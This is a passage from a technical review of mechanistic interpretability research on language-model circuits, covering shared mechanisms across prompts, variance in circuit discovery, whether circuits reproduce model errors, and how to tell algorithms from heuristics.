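| Proposed algorithm | Variable in the model | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit first | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Check both limits | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
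| Measure the distance from the midpoint | The midpoint of the two limits | 70% |
| Treat the range as a unit | The pair of limits | 72% |

Randomly chosen directions scored about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the others. The first two algorithms are compatible because the first describes only one of the two checks.

A flexible search can also find patterns that mean nothing. In a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task, the method still found directions that scored up to 69%. However, their score dropped to 0% when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts. The directions they had found in Alpaca passed the same checks:

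- Directions learned with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 scored 95% with the limits $2.51 and $5.51.
- Adding irrelevant text before the instruction left the score at 83%.
- Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also gave 83%. The match weakened mainly in the last few layers at the end of the prompt, where the model settles on the word to output.

The two-check algorithm scored 71% even on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, so the model seems to use much the same variables when it makes a mistake.

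These results are good evidence that Alpaca represents the outcome of each check in a form that doesn't depend on the particular limits or answer words. But the results cover only prices below $10 and ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made more errors on other ranges. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfect score wouldn't show that their algorithm is the only correct description.

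The study doesn't explain how Alpaca determines that $3.50 is more than $1.30. Alpaca could make this comparison with many partial rules, like those of the neurons in GPT-2's year circuit, and still combine the results with a simple algorithm. A model can therefore follow an algorithm at one level of description and use heuristics to compute the algorithm's variables.

### Small subspaces in six models

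Schiffman's *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, first posted in February 2026, searches for structure that different models share. A core is a small set of directions along which a model's activations vary with the input and strongly affect the output. Schiffman tested each core by keeping only the part of the activations that lies along these directions, removing that part, or flipping it to the opposite side of its average.

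In the simplest case, a single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. Schiffman found it from whether the models preferred "is" or "was" to "are" or "were". Flipping it while the models wrote text also caused errors with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have", so the direction encodes grammatical number in general. It had this effect in three GPT-2 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B.

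IOI required two cores. At the final token, Schiffman found a core of 7 to 21 dimensions in each of the six models. Flipping this core made the models choose the wrong name, but removing it often did little harm, so the information could also take other routes. Schiffman therefore extracted a second core at the repeated name. Together, the two cores have 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6% to 4.8% of each model's residual stream width.

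Schiffman extracted them using 165 sentence frames and tested them on 27 new frames with 40 new names. In the table, 1 means that the model reliably favours the right name, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that it reliably favours the wrong one.

| Model | Total dimensions | Only the cores kept | Both cores removed | Repeated-name core flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
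| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Large | 62 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 143 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 108 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The cores aren't specific to the names or sentences that Schiffman used to find them, but they don't contain all the useful information. Schiffman made them just large enough that removing them lowered the score to 0.55 or less on the original frames. On the new prompts, removing them left most models further above chance.

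### Does a shared subspace mean a shared algorithm?

We can know which directions carry a result without knowing how the model computed it. The core at the repeated name starts to matter after the model has detected the repetition. GPT-2 could have detected it by comparing names, by using the cue "and", or by combining several signals. A bag of heuristics that selects one name could also store its result in a small subspace.

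The test prompts don't resolve this either. Like the original IOI templates, they repeat only one of the two names, so different rules for choosing the other name give the same answer.

A further experiment comes closer to testing for a shared procedure. In each model, Schiffman fitted a linear map that predicts the state of the final-token core from the state of the repeated-name core. Schiffman then replaced the repeated-name core's state with its state from a prompt in which the other name repeats. Each model's own map predicted an average of 77% of the resulting change at the final token. A map from another model predicted 60%, and a deliberately mismatched map predicted about 0%.

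This is evidence that the models pass information between these two positions in similar ways, but it covers only the later part of the task. The maps could also be similar because the models represent the same few facts about the sentence, such as which name repeats and where it appears.

The same paper has better evidence of a shared algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition. Schiffman fitted a map for the effect of adding 1 to the answer, and in all three networks the map was a rotation, though the frequencies differed. This map describes an arithmetic operation, whereas the IOI map describes how a result reaches the end of the prompt. Schiffman likewise cautions that showing a subspace is necessary, sufficient and controllable doesn't fully describe a mechanism.

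### Why these mechanisms might be general

The general mechanisms described here all seem to convert different inputs into a shared representation, then apply the same operation to it. This is an inference from a few cases, and none of these studies tested it. Induction heads match on "preceded by this token", whatever the token is. Successor heads increment an item's place in its sequence, using a representation that numbers and months partly share. Alpaca reduces different prices and limits to the same two yes-or-no results.

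A shared representation supports a general mechanism only if later components use it in the same way for every value. GPT-2 represents start years in order, but removing that order barely affected its year comparisons. The limits of successor heads are also consistent with this, since the arithmetic broke down for days and letters, where the mod 10 features didn't provide a usable code.

Trott suggests another reason why induction heads are so widespread. They operate directly on tokens, and tracking earlier sequences of tokens is an obvious way to predict the next one, which is what language models are trained to do. Successor heads may be widespread for a similar reason, because numbered lists and dates are common in ordinary text. Questions that compare 110 cm with 1.2 m are much rarer, so training may put less pressure on a model to develop one exact method for them.

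## Does one task have one mechanism?

Induction heads show that one mechanism can handle many inputs. Researchers looking for a circuit usually assume, without testing it, that the same is true of their task. They collect prompts that seem to pose the same problem and use a program to estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the answer on each prompt. The program then averages each connection's scores over all the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections, usually enough to reach a faithfulness of at least 80%.

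This procedure returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that no step checks whether the prompts share a computation. If they don't, a researcher may describe several mechanisms as one algorithm.

### A circuit made from two tasks

To see what averaging can hide, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding (questions about boxes). They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using addition prompts, box prompts and an even mixture of the two. Each search used 600 prompts, and each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts.

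| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits failed on each other's task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for addition and entity binding. But the mixed circuit did at least as well as the separate ones on both tasks, so someone who saw only its scores could easily conclude that the tasks share a mechanism.

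The mixed circuit's connections suggest that it combines two mechanisms. It shared 15% of its connections with the addition circuit alone, 55% with the box circuit alone and 28% with both. The other 2% appeared in neither.

This can also happen with an uneven mixture. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with prompts that repeat a sequence of names. Once IOI prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the resulting circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit.

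Mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both tasks. When the researchers used a cruder method to estimate the connections' importance, the circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. They conclude that a faithful circuit can hide two mechanisms, but they don't claim that every mixture has this effect.

### Variants of a single task

To find out whether the same problem arises within a single task, Rai and colleagues created 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion. Some variants added people, boxes or numbers. Others changed the wording, the order of the names or the position of the queried box. Still others changed the labels, for instance by replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

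The researchers compared pairs of variants that differed in only one of these respects, in up to three models. They measured the faithfulness of one variant's circuit on the other variant. They counted transfer as a failure if that circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation between test prompts could explain.

| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
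|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Replacing names with letters in IOI produced one of these pairs.

Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, or two different mechanisms may share some parts. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two didn't work for sums of three. The longer sum could use the same mechanism plus an extra step.

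The totals also reflect the entity-binding task, which uses boxes, more than tasks in general, because it supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The threshold for failure was also fairly low. Chance variation was typically about 0.06 on the faithfulness scale, so a modest shortfall could count as a failure, just as a collapse did.

Some circuits did perform much worse on other versions of their task. With eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer between positions weakened steadily with distance. Retrieval by position dominates at both ends of a list, so a switch between the three binding mechanisms doesn't easily explain the drop. The model might use one positional mechanism that involves different connections for different positions.

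### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version has four steps:

1. Score every connection separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each set into 20 numbers and group the prompts with similar numbers.
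4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The program receives no labels for a prompt's task or variant. Given a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts for GPT-2 small, it formed seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

It also did well on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits for these groups clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups.

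For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also had to specify the number of groups within each task, because their automatic method created too many. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where a mechanism changes that still need testing.

### Circuits that change with the wording

Franco and colleagues avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. They start with the components that directly affect the answer and identify the earlier outputs that made each attention head attend where it did. They then repeat this for the heads that produced those outputs. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt for patching.

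Researchers traced circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and grouped the prompts whose circuits were most alike. In GPT-2 small, the prompts formed two groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". So even if a task has several circuits, how prompts divide among them can differ from model to model.

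In GPT-2, the two groups differ most clearly in the signals that reach one name mover, head 9 in layer 9. When Mary comes second, four earlier heads mark her as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to the marked name. When she comes first, this signal can't pick her out, and the name mover relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

A circuit drawn as a set of heads would not show this difference. But the descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote them. In GPT-2, only 63% of the signals had a description that matched the texts where the signal was strongest more closely than it matched random texts.

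Franco and colleagues found the same pattern across languages when they gave mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model's circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. It reused many components across languages, but some of the signals between components were specific to one language.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used another method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* and found that wording matters in IOI, the year comparison and subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between singular and plural verbs. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

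In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, different sentence templates led to different circuits. The difference was clearest for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

People can phrase a task in endless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it. They also warn against relying on a task circuit to control a model. In one case, they patched a circuit for promoting plural verbs from one prompt onto another, where the model favoured singular verbs instead.

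Training models to use fewer non-zero weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits, didn't clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The templates may simply have shared more general-purpose components.

But two circuits can have different connections and still do the same job. For example, the year circuit in GPT-2 small also worked on a differently worded prompt, even though a new search on that prompt might have selected other connections.

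### Different circuits for the same prompts

A search can find a different circuit even when the prompts stay the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With all connections outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

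Chen and colleagues then found 20 such circuits. One search produced a circuit with only three connections, and they could still find a good circuit after ruling out any one of the three. They conclude that a single task has many valid circuits and that none of them is *the* mechanism.

It is less clear that the model normally uses these circuits as independent routes. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves about 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The second circuit works by itself, but what remains of it fails alongside the rest of the model. The search may have assembled working routes that don't operate independently in the intact model.

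### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that different circuits can reflect a single mechanism. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word and ten more words, followed by the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next.

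The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that drew words from all four. They ran three independent circuit searches per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed only slightly specialised by frequency. Two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model but tiny. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the variation came from repeating the search with newly drawn words.

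Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one condition helped mainly with that condition. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition's prompts and by 73 points on prompts from the other conditions. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81–97% as large as the gain on the condition whose connections were added.

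The connections specific to one condition achieved 0% accuracy on their own, but those found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but work in much the same way.

They also copied the model's internal state at the end of one prompt into its run on another. The model then gave the first prompt's target equally often whether the words came from the same band or different bands. This is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the other results, because copying worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. It therefore doesn't show that the model reached the answer in the same way.

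A method that always found circuits interchangeable would give the same result, so the researchers needed a case with two real mechanisms. They used their six small transformers, which copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from a memorised mapping under another.

Here the method detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

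This control makes the main result much more convincing. It is an easy case, though, because copying depended on attention heads and the memorised mapping depended on MLPs. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't show their method would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model. Their circuits also ignore token positions, so if two bands used the same connection at different positions, the test would treat it as shared.

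The result also held for subject-verb agreement. The researchers varied how common the nouns were and found another 75 circuits. Connections specific to one frequency band were 94–99% as helpful on the other bands. Only one model had a reliable advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the band used to find its circuit.

### Whole components and single neurons

Whether a task seems to have one circuit also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared coarse circuits, made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, with finer ones made of single MLP neurons. It tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI, logic and school science questions.

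For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of components or neurons. A task's circuit contained those selected for at least half of its prompts. They then measured two properties:

- Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

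| Level of detail | Median consistency | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

At the coarse level, nearly the same components appear for every prompt in a task, but ablating them damages other tasks almost as much as the task itself. Many of them are MLP layers that the model seems to need for almost everything. In Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. High consistency at this level is therefore poor evidence that a task has its own mechanism.

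The neurons are more specific to a task but vary greatly from prompt to prompt. We would expect this variation from a bag of heuristics for addition, where different numbers activate different rules. A single procedure that used many interchangeable neurons could also produce it, so the variation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The circuit that researchers find also depends heavily on how they estimate importance. Li and Subramani compared two estimation methods and found that, at the coarse level, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparisons between circuits are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers found the circuits in the same way.

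### What the prompts varied

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things about the prompts and ran different tests.

| Study | What varied | Did the circuits differ? | Did they work on each other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Yes, almost completely | Yes, the prompts were the same |
| Makou and colleagues | How common the words were | Yes | Yes, for the most part |
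| Rai and colleagues | Number of items, wording, position and labels | Partly | Often in only one direction |
| Franco and colleagues | Order of names, wording and language | Yes, including their signals | No test |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Yes, sometimes almost completely | No systematic test |

The first two rows show that different connections are weak evidence for different mechanisms. Data from Rai and colleagues also support this. The median overlap between circuits was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions. Overlap therefore couldn't distinguish full transfer from partial transfer.

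Failed transfer is better evidence, especially when it occurs in both directions, because a one-way failure can have a simpler cause. In the copying task, the largest Pythia model's circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but its circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Rai and colleagues kept circuit size fixed, so size can't explain their one-way failures, but a harder variant of a task could still require connections that an easier one doesn't.

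Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in how the prompts were varied. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the structure of a copying prompt, so the model can apply the same rule at the same positions. But reversing the names in an IOI prompt changes which cues point to the right person, even though a human reader would call it the same task.

Two of the studies tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M, which allows a partial comparison. The circuit changed with the template, whereas noun frequency made little difference beyond the variation between repeated searches, with an overlap of 0.69 between frequency bands and 0.71 within them. But Wu and colleagues didn't systematically test whether circuits for different templates could replace each other, so some of the differences they found between templates may also be phantom specialisation.

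The studies' results agree where they tested transfer on similar tasks. The sequence completion task that Rai and colleagues used is also a form of copying, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. There is therefore good evidence that copying uses one mechanism across the variations tested, and some evidence that IOI uses several.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, instead of relying on human judgement to separate tasks. But "the same circuit" can't mean the same connections, since repeated searches for a circuit on one kind of prompt select different connections. A workable definition would have to group prompts by whether their circuits are interchangeable.

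## Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

Two procedures can agree on every question a model gets right but differ on those it gets wrong. For many pairs of lengths, comparing only the numbers gives the same answer as converting the units exactly, but for 110 cm and 1.2 m it wrongly picks 110 cm as longer. If a model gets that pair wrong, exact conversion is a correct way to do the task but doesn't describe how the model does it.

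Right answers are a weak test when a model is nearly always right, because any two accurate systems mostly agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, made this point about image recognition. If two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two systems that are each 99% accurate would agree on about 98% of inputs even if their errors were independent. Geirhos and his co-authors measured how far the agreement between neural networks and people exceeded this baseline. The agreement was barely above the baseline on two of three sets of altered images, so the networks and the people probably used very different strategies. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this measure is zero if exactly one of the systems is perfect and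 undefined if both are.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small picks the right name about 99% of the time. The three-step algorithm is right on every standard prompt, so it agrees with GPT-2 small about 99% of the time but explains none of the model's errors.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026, tests whether circuits do better. For each prompt, the researchers fixed a list of candidate answers (for IOI, the two names) and took the highest-scoring one as the answer. They then calculated correct agreement, the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement, the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives.

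GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The table shows how four circuits did under mean ablation, which replaces the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages. Wang and colleagues built the first circuit by hand, and automated searches found the other three.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
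| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduced fewer than half of GPT-2's errors, which is worse than picking between the two names at random. They gave the right name on most of the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, and the hand-built circuit did so on 85% of them. Over all prompts, the hand-built circuit agreed with GPT-2 about 98.8% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always gave the right name.

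The automated searches selected circuits for matching GPT-2's output probabilities, whether or not its answers were right. But GPT-2 got only 135 of the 13,000 prompts wrong, so its errors could have little effect on a search. In one search, the researchers gave errors half of the total weight. Agreement with GPT-2 rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. GPT-2's right answers are more than 100 times as common as its errors, so in ordinary use this circuit would lose roughly 30 matches on right answers for each additional error it matched.

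The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the search prompts wrong on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

### Restoring what the circuit left out

The researchers next asked whether the hand-built IOI circuit was missing components that cause GPT-2's errors. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at a single position in the sentence, and selected 63. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong.

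Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers, so a single overall agreement score would have barely changed.

Random extensions with a similar structure also helped, but much less, reproducing 17% to 41% of the errors. A general bias towards the wrong name does not explain the extended circuit's result either. When the researchers instead raised the subject's logit by a constant in the original circuit, losing the same number of right answers, it reproduced only 20% of the errors. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, the extension lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had planned to allow. It also more than triples the number of head positions in the circuit.

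One of the errors came from the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where GPT-2 prefers "Courtney" to the correct answer, "Sara". The original circuit leaves out heads that carry information about the object, here the bone. In the extended circuit, this information changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy her name.

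To test this explanation, the researchers copied the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, which then made the same mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. They also replaced the added heads' input at the object's position with the input those heads would have received if the object were a "snack". The extended circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during this swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

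A second cause of errors is that five first-layer heads omitted from the circuit alter the representation of the right name before the name movers compute their attention. Copying the altered representation into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The three-step algorithm doesn't use the object, yet the object can determine which name GPT-2 chooses. The researchers don't know why a bone has this effect, but they have shown that some errors come from specific computations that the circuit omits, not just from random noise.

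### Where the gap narrows

Some of the gap arises because models tend to make errors when two answers have nearly equal logits, so even a slight disturbance from ablation can change the answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared errors with correct answers that the model had given by equally small margins.

In several of the science-question tests, comparing right answers and errors with matching margins removed much of the gap between them. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers on the harder questions, but only 46.7% of those with margins matching the errors. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so close calls were hard to preserve whether the model was right or wrong. Margins don't explain the gap for IOI, where the hand-built circuit reproduced 94.9% of right answers with matching margins but only 14.8% of errors.

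Some circuits do reproduce errors well. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model has to choose the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. One circuit found by an automated method reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors, which is much better than guessing, but only 65.6% of its right answers.

A gap can also be small because the circuit reproduces fewer of the model's correct answers. For the hand-built docstring circuit, ablating with activations from another prompt instead of averages reduced the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%. The choice of ablation is hard to standardise. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure.

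Simple corrections to a circuit's output can also recover some of the model's errors. On the harder science questions, adding a separate fixed amount to each answer letter's logit raised one Qwen2.5 0.5B circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8%, and its correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit may have lost a general preference for certain letters. The correction improves the match but doesn't show how the model produces such a preference.

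The same pattern fits other tests in which a circuit or set of components appears to outperform the model. S2 hacking lets the isolated IOI circuit outperform GPT-2 when both names repeat. In the parentheses task of Rai and colleagues, the sound components alone would give the right answer where faulty ones cause the full model to make errors. For arithmetic, counting the heuristics that support the right answer did little to explain Llama3-8B's errors.

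### The worst cases for three circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had already argued in 2024 that averages hide a circuit's failures. They searched for prompts on which a circuit and its model disagree most, whether or not the model is right. They measured disagreement by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For each circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with those from a second prompt and examined a million pairs of prompts.

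| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Year comparison | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 |

In one of the worst IOI cases, the prompt describes Alicia and Steven having fun at a hospital and ends with "Steven gave a kiss to". GPT-2's top answer was "Alicia", but the circuit's was "Steven", with over 200 times the probability of its next choice. The circuit therefore made a mistake that the model didn't. The failures in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* are the reverse, with the model making mistakes that the circuit doesn't. A full account of the model would have to avoid both kinds of failure.

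The circuit did especially badly on prompts with a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, though they didn't identify any. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits the later finding that heads omitted from the circuit carry information about the object.

The figures in the table come from tests in which the second prompt closely resembled the first and, for IOI, had the same place and object. When the researchers allowed any second prompt, the average divergence for IOI rose to 5.15. They justify this harsher test by arguing that the three-step algorithm doesn't depend on the place or object. But an unrestricted second prompt can also introduce misleading information. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the second prompt was the same function with an argument called "file", and the circuit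 usually answered "file" although the first prompt had no such argument.

The year circuit performed well under both versions. In its worst case with closely matched prompts, GPT-2 preferred 1530 as the end of sanctions that began in 1520, while the circuit preferred 1521. Both answers are valid. The preference for a round number seems to depend partly on components outside the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* left out the year task because GPT-2 makes no errors on it.

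Searching through samples can miss the input where a circuit's output differs most from the model's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops methods that find a circuit and prove that the difference between the two outputs stays within a set limit for every input in a region around chosen examples.

### What counts as an error

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (May 2026) audited GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* and found an accuracy of 79.7%. They describe this as consistent with earlier work, but Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3%.

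The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the right name scored higher than the other name. The audit let GPT-2 continue the sentence with any words and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. A continuation starting with "the" or "her" was therefore a failure, even if GPT-2 gave Mary a much higher probability than John. Such continuations could be common, since GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of only 49% in Wang and colleagues' study. At that study's error rate, we would expect GPT-2 to score the wrong name higher on only about two of the audit's 300 prompts.

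Most of GPT-2's failures in the audit were on prompts in which someone gave "the keys" to another person. It failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the others. This is probably because "the keys to" is often followed by a thing, as in "the keys to the house", but the audit doesn't report what the model wrote instead. If that is the reason, the model went wrong before choosing between the names, so a circuit judged by how much the model favors one name over the other can't explain the failure.

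The audit also shows that a correlation can easily look like an explanation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state before layer 8 into 24,576 features, and looked for those that were more active in failed runs. The strongest was a feature for cryptographic keys. It seemed plausible that GPT-2 had confused two meanings of "key" and that this had disrupted its choice.

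But removing the feature didn't improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature ranked first in only one of five sets of randomly generated prompts, whereas the model failed on the keys prompts at least 75% of the time in all five. The word's effect is therefore consistent, but its cause inside the model remains unknown. Removing one feature at one layer doesn't rule out a cause that involves several features or starts in an earlier layer.

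### The same mistakes from different mechanisms

A circuit that reproduces most of the model's errors passes a test that many published circuits fail, but it may still work differently from the model. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same output. Matching outputs, including errors, is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

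Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that many different explanations can agree perfectly with the same model. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

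Interventions also failed to show which algorithm the network used. The researchers looked for places in the network that behaved like the internal variables of two different XOR algorithms, and found perfect matches for both.

These networks are far simpler than language models. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network on several functions at once, so it might fall further in a language model, which learns a vast number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to demonstrate it.

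Agreement on a single error is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues note that a circuit can compute a very different function from the model and still match its output on one input. Such a coincidence is especially likely in IOI, because there is only one wrong name to choose.

Finding that a circuit and the model make the same errors also doesn't by itself show whether the circuit uses an algorithm or heuristics, because either could produce GPT-J's sums that are off by 10. A circuit that reproduced all of these errors would contain the components responsible for them, but researchers would still have to find out which kind of computation those components carry out.

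## How can an algorithm be told from a collection of heuristics?

Looking at a circuit's neurons one at a time doesn't reveal whether they together implement an algorithm. For example, an invented circuit for the year task has one neuron for each threshold t from 1 to 98. Neuron t fires when the last two digits of the start year, YY, are at least t. It then lowers by 1 the logit of every year up to t.

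If the start year is 32, neurons 1 to 32 fire. Only neuron 32 lowers the logit of year 32, two neurons lower that of year 31, and none lowers that of year 33. In general, the logit of year y (from 1 upwards) changes by

−max(0, YY − y + 1)

The change is zero for every year after the start year and negative for the rest, so if nothing else affects the logits, every valid year scores higher than every invalid one. Each neuron applies a simple range rule, but together the neurons compute greater-than exactly.

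Suppose the circuit has thresholds only at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. With a start year of 49, the neurons with thresholds at 10, 20, 30 and 40 fire and lower the logits of years up to 40. Years 41 to 49 keep the same score as the valid years from 50 to 99, so nine of the 59 top-scoring years are wrong. With a start year of 50, the neuron with its threshold at 50 fires too, and the comparison is exact again.

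### Five criteria applied to the two circuits

Both circuits consist of the same kind of local rule. The table applies five possible criteria for an algorithm to them.

| Criterion | 98 thresholds | 9 thresholds |
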